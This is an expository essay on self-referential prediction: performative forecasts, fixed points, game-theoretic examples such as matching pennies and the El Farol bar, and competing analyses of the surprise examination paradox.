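# Can an inductive reasoner act when its choice depends on predicting those who predict it?

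## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people, unlike a forecast of rain, can change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two opposite examples. When a navigation service reports that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and the route fills up. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast is self-defeating if acting on it makes it false, as with the traffic report, and self-confirming if acting on it makes it true, as with the video site's prediction. Economists have worried about such forecasts for a century. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy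 it described.

The difficulty is greatest in what economists call games, situations where each person's outcome depends on what the others choose. A game is self-referential if a player's best choice depends on a forecast of what others expect that player to do. A footballer taking a penalty wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper does not expect, while the goalkeeper tries to predict which side the footballer will choose. Both need a forecast, and it is not obvious whether they can get one from the record of past penalties or by reasoning about what the other is trying to achieve.

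### Predicting from records and predicting from goals

From here on, an inductive reasoner is one that forecasts what others will do from observed regularities, without deducing it from their goals. Goal-based prediction means forecasting what someone will do by assuming they choose what best serves their goal. Most people use both methods all day and rarely notice the difference, because the two usually give the same forecast.

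Forecasting from past attendance and forecasting from what people want can give opposite results, as a problem in the economist Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) shows. Each week, a hundred people decide separately whether to go to a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come, and all anyone knows is how many came in past weeks. Suppose 35 came last week. An inductive reasoner whose rule is "the same as last week" forecasts 35 and goes. If she instead considers what the other regulars want, she forecasts a full house and stays at home, because they all want an uncrowded evening, have all seen the figure of 35, and will all come if they take it at face value.

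Neither method is reliable here. The record fits too many rules. For one run of attendance figures, Arthur's rules include repeating last week's figure (35), mirroring it around 50 (65), and repeating the figure from two weeks ago (22) or five weeks ago (76). She would go out on two of these forecasts and stay in on the other two. Goal-based prediction has a different problem, because the other 99 can use it too. If they all conclude that the bar will be packed, they all stay at home and the bar is empty. In a later essay Arthur describes a "self-referential sequence" of expectations, in which each guess about the others calls for a choice that undermines the guess. He concludes that logic cannot settle such a game however rational the players are.

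In easier games, goal-based prediction gives a firm answer without any data. The textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) has a two-player example in which the second player does better by choosing "right" whatever the first player does, getting 3 instead of 2 in one case and 1 instead of 0 in the other. The first player can therefore predict "right" without having seen anyone play. An inductive reasoner in the first player's position would have no past play to predict from. Self-referential games are hard because they have no choice that is best whatever the other player does, so a player can't begin by predicting that choice.

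### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the smallest game of this kind, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Her opponent's winnings are the reverse.

Suppose the matcher forecasts that her opponent will play heads with probability p. Playing heads then earns her, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

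and playing tails earns her 1 − 2p. So she plays heads when p is above one half and tails when it is below. With p = 0.7, heads earns 0.4 a round and tails loses 0.4, and the decision looks easy.

If her opponent knows that she forecasts a 0.7 chance of him playing heads, he can work out that she will play heads, so he plays tails. The actual chance of him playing heads is then zero. If she forecasts 0.3, she plays tails, and he foresees this and plays heads for certain. Any forecast other than 0.5 commits her to one side of the coin, and he can win by playing the other side if he knows her choice in advance.

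The game's only stable forecast, meaning one that is still correct after everyone has acted on it, is p = 1/2. At that value both formulas come to zero, so heads and tails earn the same and the forecast gives a player no reason to choose one over the other. It gives her no reason to prefer tossing a coin, either. As Osborne explains, a player's average earnings are an average of what her two actions earn, weighted by her own probabilities, so a random mixture of the two can never be the only best choice. Either one of the actions is better than the mixture, or everything she could do is equally good.

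The forecast of one half stays correct only if the matcher is unpredictable, but the forecast gives her no motive to be. It makes heads and tails equally good for her, so she could break the tie by playing heads every time. An opponent who knew her habit would then play tails every time, and the forecast would be wrong.

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a way of choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Osborne also interprets this equilibrium as a large population in which half the people always play heads, the other half always play tails, and chance decides who meets whom. An inductive reasoner who joined that population would soon learn, correctly,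 that half the people play heads, but she would still have no reason to prefer heads or tails.

A Nash equilibrium describes play that has already settled, not how players come to hold the forecasts it requires. Osborne distinguishes beliefs that players form by analysing the payoffs from beliefs they form by watching what others do. This distinction is close to the one between goal-based prediction and induction.

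### When a stable forecast exists

Matching pennies has a stable forecast, though an unhelpful one. If people adopt a forecast p for an event and act on it, the event will happen with some frequency f(p). The forecast is stable when f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. Some situations have no stable forecast because f has no fixed point.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which no published forecast can be correct. Policymakers impose social distancing if the published probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. The actual probability of many infections is therefore 1 if the forecast is one half or less, and 0 if it is higher, so no forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it. This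 is true even for a forecaster who knows everything about the disease and the policymakers.

Matching pennies maps forecasts to outcomes in almost the same way as the epidemic. If the matcher's forecast probability of heads is below one half, her opponent plays heads for certain, and if it is above one half, he plays tails for certain. At exactly one half, his play depends on how she breaks the tie. If she always breaks it with the same choice, no forecast can be accurate, as in the epidemic. If she tosses a fair coin, the opponent is indifferent too, so he may play heads half the time and make the forecast true.

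This map has no stable forecast because it jumps. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a theorem from topology to show that a continuous map, one without jumps, always has a stable forecast. When there is only a single probability to forecast, a drawing is enough to show this, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. The drawing is a square with forecasts along the bottom, actual frequencies up the side, and a diagonal along which the two are equal. The graph of f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is stable. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if f is continuous, f(p) − p must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

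Suppose the chance of a jam on a road falls linearly from 90 percent when drivers hear that a jam is impossible to 30 percent when they hear that it is certain. If the announced probability is p, the actual probability is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. The two are equal when p = 0.5625. A service that announces a 56 percent chance of a jam will therefore be approximately right even though drivers respond to the forecast, so Morgenstern was too pessimistic about cases like this one.

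Crowds often respond smoothly to a forecast because different people change their minds at different thresholds. A single opponent who always makes his best reply switches abruptly from always playing heads to always playing tails as the forecast crosses one half. Continuity is therefore a reasonable assumption for traffic but not for a two-person contest, at least until the players randomize.

Boeken and colleagues suggest one way round the jump, which is to forecast the outcome of each response separately. The forecasts would be many infections without distancing and few with it. Publishing them does not make them false, and policymakers still learn what they need to know. The same method helps the matcher much less. If her opponent predicts her correctly, the forecasts would be "he plays tails if I play heads" and "he plays heads if I play tails". Both are correct, but both of her actions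 lose 1, so they are tied again.

The forecaster can also get around the problem by randomising. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average, by quite demanding standards, however abruptly people respond to them. With the epidemic map, suppose the forecaster announces 0.49 on half of all occasions and 0.51 on the other half. The event always follows 0.49 and never follows 0.51, so it happens half the time, which matches the average forecast. Someone who checks the record and treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike finds almost nothing wrong.

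Perdomo warns that such forecasts can be undesirable because they may pass these checks while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The problem is worse for the matcher if her opponent also sees each announcement. When the forecast is 0.51, she plays heads and her opponent plays tails, and when it is 0.49, she plays tails and her opponent plays heads. She loses every round despite following a forecaster with a very good average record, so in self-referential games a forecaster can be accurate on average and still be of little use for choosing.

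### The meeting game

Other games have too many stable forecasts. Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot contact each other, and each can go to the café or the station. Each gains 1 if they meet and nothing if they do not. If one friend thinks the other is more likely to go to the café, she goes there, and a friend who foresees this goes there too. The same reasoning applies to the station. So a forecast that both will certainly go to the café confirms itself, and so does a forecast that both will certainly go to the station. A forecast that each has a one-half chance of going to the café is also stable if both choose by tossing a coin, but then they miss each other half the time.

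The friends can't predict where to meet from their goals alone, because both want the same thing, each knows it, and the café serves the purpose as well as the station. A history of meeting at the café would settle the matter if both relied on it, which gives the inductive reasoner an advantage here. If there is no history, or it points both ways, the outcome depends on accident. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that when a forecasting procedure repeatedly adjusts a prediction to the outcomes it produced, the stable forecast it reaches can depend on contingent facts such as where it started. In the meeting game, a shared starting forecast of 0.6 for the café leads the friends to the café, and one of 0.4 leads them to the station.

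A history can also mislead. In Osborne's version of the game, one person prefers a Bach concert and the other a Stravinsky concert, but both would rather go together than alone. Each earns 2 if they are together at his or her favourite, 1 if they are together at the other concert, and 0 if they are apart. The three Nash equilibria are both at Bach, both at Stravinsky, and a mixed one in which each goes to his or her own favourite with probability two thirds. In the mixed equilibrium, they end up together only four times in nine and each earns two thirds on average, less than the 1 either would earn by always meeting at the other's favourite.

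Now suppose each of them forecasts that the other will repeat last week's choice. If they miss each other in the first week, each goes the next week to where the other was, and they miss each other again. This repeats forever, so both inductive reasoners are wrong every week even though the pattern is perfectly regular. Osborne remarks that the model leaves out the possibility that a player notices the pattern. Noticing it may not be enough, because if both do so in the same week, each expects the other to switch and so stays put, and they miss each other again.

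### The surprise examination

Philosophers have studied a classroom story with some of the same features since the 1940s. In the version in Dietzfelbinger's *Dismantling the Surprise Test “Paradox”* (2026), a teacher announces on a Friday that there will be a test on one day of the following week, and that it will be a surprise. The class meets every day from Monday to Friday, and the school allows at most one test a week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* defines a test as a surprise if and only if the student cannot know beforehand on which day it will occur.

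The students trust their teacher and reason backward from the end of the week. If the test were on Friday, they would know by that morning that it was coming, because no other day would remain. It would not be a surprise, so they rule out Friday. If the test were on Thursday, they would know that morning too, because three days would have passed without a test and they have already ruled out Friday. The same step rules out Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday. From this reasoning, called the elimination argument, they conclude that no surprise test can take place, and they relax.

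On Wednesday the teacher hands out the test papers. None of the students expected a test that day, so the announcement seems to have come true after all.

Nearly everyone who hears the story feels sure that the students have made a mistake, but people still disagree about what it is. In *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, Chow (1998) put the number of published papers on the paradox at nearly a hundred, and many more have followed.

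The teacher's position looks much like that of the opponent in matching pennies. She wants a day that the students do not forecast, and they are trying to forecast the day she wants. One question is how much the elimination argument depends on the students predicting her from her goal. They never consult a record of earlier tests. They cross out Friday because a test then would be no surprise. In doing so, they may be counting on the teacher to avoid any day that would spoil her plan, which is goal-based prediction, or they may only be taking her announcement to be true. Dietzfelbinger holds that the main ingredient is the teacher's rationality, meaning that she always picks an option that is good for her if she has one. In his view, the students go wrong by treating this rationality as a mathematical truth.

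The other question is whether players in self-referential games in general can work out what to do from past regularities alone, or must at some point also reason from what the other players want.

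## The view that the surprise-exam argument depends on the teacher's goal

Dietzfelbinger aims to show that the students mistake a sensible prediction about their teacher for something they have proved. Dietzfelbinger writes out their reasoning in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and looks for lines that do not follow from earlier ones.

### Knowledge and surprise

The teacher has six options: a test on one of the five days, or no test. In Dietzfelbinger's framework, the students take some statements as given, called axioms, and know whatever they can prove from them. One axiom is always that exactly one of the six options will happen. Anything more they could know about the teacher's choice would rule out options, so their knowledge amounts to a list of the options they cannot rule out. There are 64 possible lists (2 to the power 6), including an empty one for axioms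 that contradict each other.

He puts the options in order, with "no test" after Friday. A day counts as surprising if it is still on the list and the students cannot prove that the test comes by that day. This definition fits what happens in the classroom. By Thursday morning, the students have seen three days pass without a test. If they could also prove that the test comes by Thursday, they would know it was that day. Otherwise, some later option is still open, and a test that morning surprises them.

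It follows that a test would be a surprise on any day on the list, unless that day is the last entry. With all six options on the list, a test would be a surprise even on Friday, because on Friday morning the students cannot rule out that there will be no test. If they strike out "no test", Friday becomes the last entry and a test that day would no longer be a surprise.

### Five steps that do not follow

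The announcement is partly about itself, which makes it awkward to put into logic. The students may assume that it is true when they reason, and anything they prove with its help becomes part of what they know, which can change which days are surprising. Dietzfelbinger builds all of this into his version of the announcement, so he cannot be accused of beating the students by taking away their tools. Their argument then has five steps:

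1. The teacher has promised a test, so her choice is not "no test". Therefore it is provable that she cannot choose "no test", and the students strike it out.
2. Friday is now the last entry, so a Friday test would not be a surprise. She has promised a surprise, so her choice is not Friday. Therefore it is provable that she cannot choose Friday, and they strike it out.
3. They strike out Thursday in the same way.
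4. They strike out Wednesday.
5. They strike out Tuesday.

Only Monday is left, so the students can prove that the test is on Monday. The test then cannot be a surprise, which contradicts the announcement.

Each step is correct up to the word "therefore". If the announcement is true, the teacher has not chosen "no test", and if the test must come by Friday, she has not chosen Friday either. But these are facts about the one option she has picked. To rule out an option, the students must prove from what they know that she could not have picked it. The sentence "she can't choose Friday" can mean either that she has not picked Friday or that she could not have. Similarly, we might say that a man who has promised to be home by six can't take the seven o'clock train, even though the train is still running.

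Dietzfelbinger supports this with counterexamples. For the first step, suppose the students know only that one of the six options will happen, and the teacher picks Wednesday. The announcement is true, because there is a test and the students cannot prove on Wednesday morning that it is that day. Yet "no test" is still on their list. For the second step, suppose they do know that the test will come by Friday, and the teacher picks Wednesday again. The announcement is still true even though Friday is on the list, because the teacher is free to choose an earlier day. The same construction, with a shorter list each time, gives counterexamples to the steps that rule out Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday.

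Once Monday is the only option left, the students' assumptions contradict each other. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so crossing out Monday as well is not a sixth unjustified step. Their conclusion that there will be no test is a separate mistake. The contradiction shows that their assumptions cannot all be true, but they have no grounds for rejecting the assumption that there will be a test.

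### The argument in a two-day week

In a week with classes only on Monday and Tuesday, the teacher has three options, and one can list every state of knowledge the students could be in.

| Options the students cannot rule out | Days on which a test would surprise them |
|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday, no test | Monday and Tuesday |
| Monday, Tuesday | Monday |
| Monday, no test | Monday |
| Tuesday, no test | Tuesday |
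| A single option | None |

Suppose the teacher announces a surprise test and has secretly chosen Monday. The students begin in the top row. They reason correctly that she has chosen a day and not "no test", so they strike out "no test" and move to the second row. Nothing in the announcement requires this move. If they had stayed in the top row, a test on Monday or Tuesday would still have surprised them.

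In the second row, a test on Tuesday would be no surprise, because after a Monday without a test it would be the only option left. So if the announcement is true, the teacher has not chosen Tuesday. This is right again, since she has chosen Monday. The students then strike out Tuesday and move to the bottom row, where only Monday is left and no surprise is possible. But they could have stayed in the second row. Both days would then have been open on Monday morning, and the students would have had no proof that the test was that day, so the teacher would have kept her word by giving it.

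In a five-day week, the argument repeats the Tuesday step for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, so it has five unjustified steps instead of two.

### Predicting the teacher and proving what she will do

A good student might object that Tuesday is only formally open in the second row, because the teacher wants a surprise and knows that Tuesday would ruin it. She would conclude that the students can count on the teacher to avoid Tuesday.

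Dietzfelbinger does not object to this goal-based prediction as a prediction. He thinks the students are well advised to assume that their teacher is rational and will achieve her aim if she can, but they may not use that assumption as a premise in their proofs. If they could prove that the teacher avoids Tuesday, they could also prove that she chooses Monday, her only other option, and she would be unable to surprise them. He shows more generally that any axioms from which the students can prove both that there will be a test and that it will be a surprise are inconsistent.

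So the announcement cannot be true if the teacher is provably rational. Dietzfelbinger keeps the announcement true, because the teacher in the story does not lie, while nobody mentions whether she is rational. Earlier logicians, including Kaplan and Montague, had made the surprise an axiom, and many of their successors tried to avoid the contradiction by weakening the logic. Dietzfelbinger drops that axiom instead of weakening the logic.

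Dietzfelbinger explains the difference with a chess position in which White can checkmate at once. White tells her opponent, "I will checkmate you in one move." Most listeners would call this true if at least one of her moves is mate, even if she also has moves that are not. Black can be confident that she will play the winning move, but he cannot prove it from the position, because the rules allow her to play something else. He also learns nothing from her remark, because he can already see the mate on the board. Dietzfelbinger thinks the surprise test is the same. Students who know that their teacher wants to give a surprise test and has a way to do it can work out that she will, so they learn nothing from the announcement.

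The chess comparison captures the gap between predicting and proving well, but it leaves out what makes the classroom case hard. The teacher's plan fails if the students expect the test in the ordinary sense, whereas White's mate works even if Black sees it coming. A confident prediction of the teacher's behaviour can therefore undermine the behaviour it predicts.

*A value-based solution to the surprise exam paradox* (Edward 2018) supports part of this diagnosis. It argues that the students should not assume the teacher will withhold the test on a day when she believes it would not be a surprise. The argument rests on a value judgement and does not question the teacher's moral goodness. It is easy to imagine a teacher who reaches Friday without having given the test and would rather give one that everyone expects than give none. By contrast, *To give a surprise exam, use game theory* (Sober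 1998) treats the teacher's rationality as a premise.

### What the students can still work out

Another argument for the students' conclusion might work even though this one has five bad steps, so Dietzfelbinger proves a more general result. It also covers cases where the school's rules have already removed some options from the list. If the rules leave the teacher at least one day that is not the last entry on the list, the students can prove nothing from the announcement that they could not prove from the rules alone, so they cannot remove any more options.

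The proof depends on reading the announcement as Black reads White's. If the teacher is rational, "I will choose a surprising day" conveys no more than "there is a surprising day for me to choose". That second sentence is either true or false, depending on the list. If it is true, adding it to the axioms rules nothing out. If it is false, adding it produces a contradiction, but then no choice of hers could have made the announcement true. The self-reference disappears because the weaker sentence has no bearing on which day she picks.

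He works out three cases. In the original story the school's rules allow a week without a test, so all six options are on the list and any of the five days can be a surprise. If the rules guarantee a test, Friday becomes the last entry, and the teacher can surprise the students from Monday to Thursday. In the shortest case the class meets only on Monday, and the teacher may give a test or not. Her list is Monday and "no test", and a Monday test counts as a surprise.

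The results for the five-day weeks are close to what most people would say before hearing the elimination argument, and Dietzfelbinger counts this in their favour. The one-day case is stranger. The teacher in effect says, "There will be a test on Monday, and you cannot know that there will." A rational teacher can make this true only by giving the test, so anyone who knows what she wants can predict that she will give it. On Dietzfelbinger's definition the test is still a surprise, because the students have no proof that she will not skip it.

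### Whether the errors need a goal

Dietzfelbinger says that the idea of a rational teacher fits the story perfectly but is not really necessary for understanding what goes wrong in it. He never mentions what the teacher wants in his counterexamples to the five steps, which require only a list of options and a choice from that list.

His second version of the analysis makes this plainer by using modal logic, which has symbols for "the students know that" and "for all the students know, it is possible that". He argues that the students take the announcement to mean that they know there will be a surprise test, when it conveys only that a surprise test is possible. The stronger reading cannot be true. If the students knew that a surprise test was coming, every outcome they still considered possible would include one. But the latest of those outcomes cannot include a surprise test, because either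 it is "no test", or it is a day and the students would know by that morning that the test was due, since no later outcome is possible.

This proof is the elimination argument with the errors removed, and it doesn't depend on the teacher's aims. If she had picked the day by rolling a die, and a truthful colleague who saw the result had told the class that the test would be a surprise, nobody would be deliberately avoiding Friday. The students could still follow the same five steps to the same contradiction.

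The teacher's announcement is one of many statements that can be true even though the person who hears them cannot know them. The standard example, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, is "it is raining and you do not know that it is". In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) proves that in S5, the modal system Dietzfelbinger mainly uses, every statement that a single reasoner cannot know is unknowable for the same reason as Moore's example. That example does not involve anyone's goal, so a goal cannot be what makes such statements unknowable.

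The teacher's goal does help explain why the unjustified steps are so tempting, since it is easy to mistake "she would never do that" for "that cannot happen". It also explains how the students can be confident that the announcement will come true although they cannot prove it. Dietzfelbinger's views on both points are well supported, but his theorems do not establish that the elimination argument fails because of the goal.

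### Unprovable and unexpected

A different objection concerns Dietzfelbinger's definition of surprise. Students at a school that allows weeks with no test might reach Friday morning without having had one. They trust their teacher, who has never broken a promise, and put the probability of a test that day at 0.99. If she then gives the test, they count as surprised under his definition, because they could not prove that there would be one. But hardly any of them would be surprised in the everyday sense.

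The difference matters to a student deciding on Thursday evening whether to study. Suppose she would lose 10 points by taking the test unprepared, and would give up 2 points to have the evening free. If p is the probability of a test on Friday, she should study when 10p is greater than 2, that is, when p is above 0.2. At 0.99 she should study, and at 0.05 she should go out. Both cases have the same list of options, Friday and "no test", and the same verdict that a Friday test would be a surprise, so knowing what she can prove does not help her choose.

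Kim and Vasudevan, in *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, define surprise by probability instead. In their account, a test surprises a student if, just before it, she thinks it likely that there will be no test that day, meaning that her probability for no test is at least some threshold. The threshold may vary with the context but is always above one half. They point out that failing to expect something isn't enough to make it surprising, since nobody expects a fair coin to land heads but nobody is surprised when it does.

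This definition gives a very different result for the one-day week. Let p be the student's probability for a test on Monday, and set the threshold at two thirds. The test can surprise her only if 1 − p is at least 2/3, so p must be at most 1/3. Her probability for a surprise test is therefore p if p is at most 1/3 and zero if p is higher, so it is never more than 1/3. For any threshold above one half, this probability stays below one half, so Kim and Vasudevan conclude that she cannot coherently expect a surprise test. The announcement is a self-defeating forecast for a student who believes it, because a test she expects will not surprise her. Dietzfelbinger's student, by contrast, can be almost certain of the test and still count as surprised.

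The same thing happens in a two-day week with a guaranteed test. By Dietzfelbinger's definition, a Monday test is a surprise. If surprise is defined by probability instead, a Tuesday test is never a surprise, because the student is certain of it once Monday passes without a test. A Monday test is a surprise only if she gave it a probability below one half, and then her probability for a surprise test is also below one half.

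He has a good reply to part of this. The students claim to have proved that a surprise test is impossible, and answering a claimed proof means finding the step that does not follow. Defining surprise in terms of proof is right for that purpose. In discussing how to begin formalizing the announcement, Chow similarly says that "surprise" must at least mean that the students cannot deduce the date in advance. Even Kim and Vasudevan concede that probabilities do not help clarify where the fallacy lies. They locate it in the assumption that the students may accept the announcement dogmatically, which means accepting both the announcement and that they will continue to accept it whatever happens. This is close to Dietzfelbinger's complaint that the students treat as provable something they can only expect.

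But Chow's "at least" also counts against him. An exam must be impossible to deduce to be a surprise, and the Friday test shows that this is not enough. Kim and Vasudevan think a full solution must also explain how a student can believe the teacher and still be surprised. A definition that lets a student be surprised by an exam they expected with 99 percent confidence does not adequately explain this.

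In *A User's Guide to the Surprise Exam Paradoxes*, Earman (2021) makes the related complaint that the logicians' whole approach brings out features of provability only by giving the announcement contorted, self-referential readings. He wrote this before Dietzfelbinger's paper, but it applies to Dietzfelbinger's announcement, which includes a clause about what the students can prove from the announcement itself. Dietzfelbinger could answer that the self-reference turns out to be harmless in his analysis, and that his results for the original story agree with what people would say if they had never thought about it. This reply addresses the complaint about contorted readings better than it addresses the worry about probability.

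He could also say that nothing stops the student from forming a forecast of 0.99. In his own everyday version of the announcement, the teacher ends by telling the class that if they assume she is rational, they will see that there will be a surprising test. The student can assume that the teacher is rational, as long as she does not claim to have proved it. But his framework cannot represent a student who is nearly sure of the teacher's rationality. It either takes that rationality as an axiom, which leads to contradiction, or leaves it out of what the students know.

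Even if the student could record the forecast, it would help her more on some days than on others. On the morning of a one-day week, or on Friday in the original story, a rational teacher has only one way left to succeed, so the student can predict a test with as much confidence as she has in the teacher. At the start of a five-day week, all five days serve the teacher equally well by Dietzfelbinger's definition. The student can infer from the teacher's goal that there will be a test, but not which day, so on Sunday evening she still does not know whether to study.

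## The view that the argument fails whatever the teacher wants

Most earlier writers on the surprise test looked for the students' mistake without asking what the teacher wants. Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, traced the debate from 1948 and found that the largest group of authors thought the problem was that the announcement refers to itself. Others held that the students' mistake is to think they know the announcement is true. If either diagnosis is right, the elimination argument fails even when the teacher does not care whether she surprises anyone.

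### An announcement about itself

In 1958 the philosopher R. Shaw proposed replacing the vague word "unexpected" with rules of the school. Rule 1 is that there will be a test on one day of the term. Rule 2 is that, on the evening before the test, the pupils will not be able to deduce from Rule 1 that it is the next day. Together these exclude only the last day. To exclude the day before it, the school needs a Rule 3, that the pupils will not be able to deduce the date from Rules 1 and 2 together, and so on. In a five-day week, Rule 1 and four rules of this kind leave only Monday, and a fifth excludes Monday too. No test can then satisfy all the rules, but Shaw saw nothing paradoxical in that.

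The students get the same result from a single rule. They take the teacher to mean that they will not be able to deduce the date from Rule 1 and this very rule. Shaw thought the paradox came from this self-reference, and Chow explains why the students need it. If "surprise" meant only that the date does not follow from there being a test that week, they could rule out Friday but no other day. To rule out Thursday, they have to use the promise of a surprise as a premise, so the promise must be about what follows from the promise itself.

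Self-reference alone is not a fault, though. As Ardon Lyon pointed out in reply to Shaw, there is nothing wrong with "This sentence is written in black ink". Logicians also have a standard method, due to Kurt Gödel, for building such sentences in arithmetic. They give every sentence a number, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about which sentences are provable, including itself. In 1964 Frederic Fitch used this method to write the announcement for a two-day week as a sentence S, which is true if exactly one of these two lines is true:

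- The test is on Monday, and there is no proof from S that it is on Monday.
- The test is on Tuesday, and there is no proof from S and the absence of a Monday test that it is on Tuesday.

The sentence refutes itself in four steps, which Chow sets out:

1. Suppose S is true and there is no test on Monday. The Monday line is then false, so the Tuesday line is true and the test is on Tuesday. This is a proof, from S and the absence of a Monday test, that the test is on Tuesday.
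2. The Tuesday line is true only if there is no such proof, so it is false. If S is true, the Monday line must therefore be true, and the test is on Monday.
3. Step 2 is a proof from S that the test is on Monday. The Monday line is true only if there is no such proof, so it is false as well.
4. Neither line is true, so S is false.

All four of Fitch's steps are valid, unlike the five that Dietzfelbinger rejects, because Fitch starts from a different formal version of the announcement. None of the four depends on what the teacher wants, so S would still be false if a computer had printed the timetable.

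Critics found two gaps in this diagnosis. G. C. Nerlich noted in 1961 that Shaw's long list of rules produces the same puzzle, although none of those rules refers to itself. The pupils can show that the rules leave no day for a test, and a test on Wednesday would still surprise them. Jonathan Bennett reviewed the debate in 1965 and thought nobody had answered Nerlich. The second gap is that Fitch proves the announcement false, while the test on Wednesday seems to make it true. Fitch's remedy was to count a test on the last day as a surprise even if everyone expects it. That makes the announcement consistent, but few teachers would call such a test a surprise.

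Chow has a better answer. Fitch's proof shows what the students must take the teacher to mean if their argument is to work. She probably never meant that statement, S, so the proof does not show that she contradicts herself. The test on Wednesday makes a looser claim true, that the test will surprise the students psychologically, and Chow holds that their argument does not work for that claim. This defends the teacher, but it may dismiss the students' argument too quickly. By Friday morning, a class that has waited all week will expect the test in the psychological sense too. Friday therefore still seems impossible, and we need an explanation of why the students cannot go on to rule out the earlier days.

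### Consistency as a missing premise

If the announcement contradicts itself, the students can prove anything from it. On Tuesday night, for example, they can prove both that the test is on Wednesday and that it is on Thursday. Kritchman and Raz (2010) observe in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* that nobody would say such students know when the test is. They propose that the students know the test is tomorrow only if they can prove that it is tomorrow and cannot prove that it is on any other day. So the teacher promises that on the evening before the test, the students will not know its date in this sense.

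On Thursday night, after four days without a test, the students can prove that the test is on Friday. To show that a Friday test would break the promise, they must also show that they cannot prove some other date. That is the same as showing that their assumptions are consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. With m standing for the day of the test, numbered from 1 to 5, the most they can prove is

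if our assumptions are consistent, then m ≠ 5.

The "if" prevents the students from ruling out Thursday as well. To do that, they must be able to prove on Wednesday night that the test is the next day, which requires ruling out Friday unconditionally. Kritchman and Raz conclude that students who believe in their own consistency can rule out Friday, but that the test can be on any other day.

Under this result, students who believe on Wednesday night that their assumptions are consistent have ruled out Friday, so they fully expect a test on Thursday. The test still counts as a surprise, but only because their belief is not a proof. Dietzfelbinger's definition has the same weakness, which probabilistic definitions of surprise are meant to fix.

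Kritchman and Raz also run the elimination argument in pure mathematics, where nobody has a goal. They define the complexity of a whole number as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had proved that every consistent theory of the relevant kind has a limit L such that no particular number can be proved in the theory to have a complexity above L. But if a number's complexity is L or less, one can always prove this by running a program of that length that prints the number.

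There are more whole numbers from 0 to 2^(L+1) than there are programs of length L or less, so at least one of these numbers has a complexity above L. If there were exactly one, a mathematician could prove that it is complex by proving that all the others are simple. Chaitin's theorem rules this out if the theory is consistent, so consistency implies at least two complex numbers. If the theory could prove its own consistency, the mathematician could prove that there are at least two without assuming consistency, then repeat the argument to get at least three, and so on, until there were more complex numbers than numbers in the range. So the theory cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's theorem again.

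The number of complex numbers corresponds to the day of the test, with exactly one corresponding to Friday. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) compares the descent to the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, until no grains are left. Each step looks harmless, and the contradiction appears only when the step is repeated, because the step depends on a consistency that the theory cannot prove. An elimination argument can therefore fail even when nobody is pursuing an aim, but the students' argument may fail for a different reason.

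### Whether the students know the announcement

W. V. O. Quine located the mistake earlier, in the students' belief that they know the announcement is true. In the version he discussed in 1953, a judge tells a prisoner that the hangman will come at noon on one of the next seven days, and that the prisoner will not know which day until that morning. Quine reduced this to a one-day case, in which the judge says that the hangman will come tomorrow and that the prisoner does not know it now. The prisoner should consider four cases, according to whether the hangman comes and whether the prisoner knows now what will happen. Since he doesn't know, only two cases remain, one in which the hangman comes and one in which he doesn't. If the hangman comes, what the judge said is true. Quine advises the prisoner to suspend judgement "and hope for the best".

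The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as accepting the elimination argument but drawing a different conclusion from it. The argument refutes the supposition that the students know the announcement is true, but it does not refute the announcement itself. If the students do not know that there will be a surprise test, they cannot rule out any day, including Friday.

The one-day classroom version, "There is an exam tomorrow and you do not know it", has the same form as Moore's sentence about the rain. If the students knew the first half, the second half would be false, so they cannot know the whole statement, although a colleague of the teacher's can. Sorensen calls this a blindspot, a consistent statement that certain people cannot know at certain times. In 1968 Robert Binkley extended the point to announcements that cover several days. He assumed that a perfect logician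 who believes something also believes that she will go on believing it. Such a student cannot accept the announcement even on Sunday, because she would foresee that by Thursday night she could no longer believe it.

The difficulty with this answer is that the students seem to learn something from the announcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a teacher's other statements of intention, such as which topics she will cover and how she will grade. A student who missed the announcement will prepare less well than her classmates. Quine can defend himself without denying all knowledge of the future, since the students cannot know the one-day sentence however much they trust their teacher. But on Sunday, with five days ahead, it is much harder to believe that they know nothing of what she has told them.

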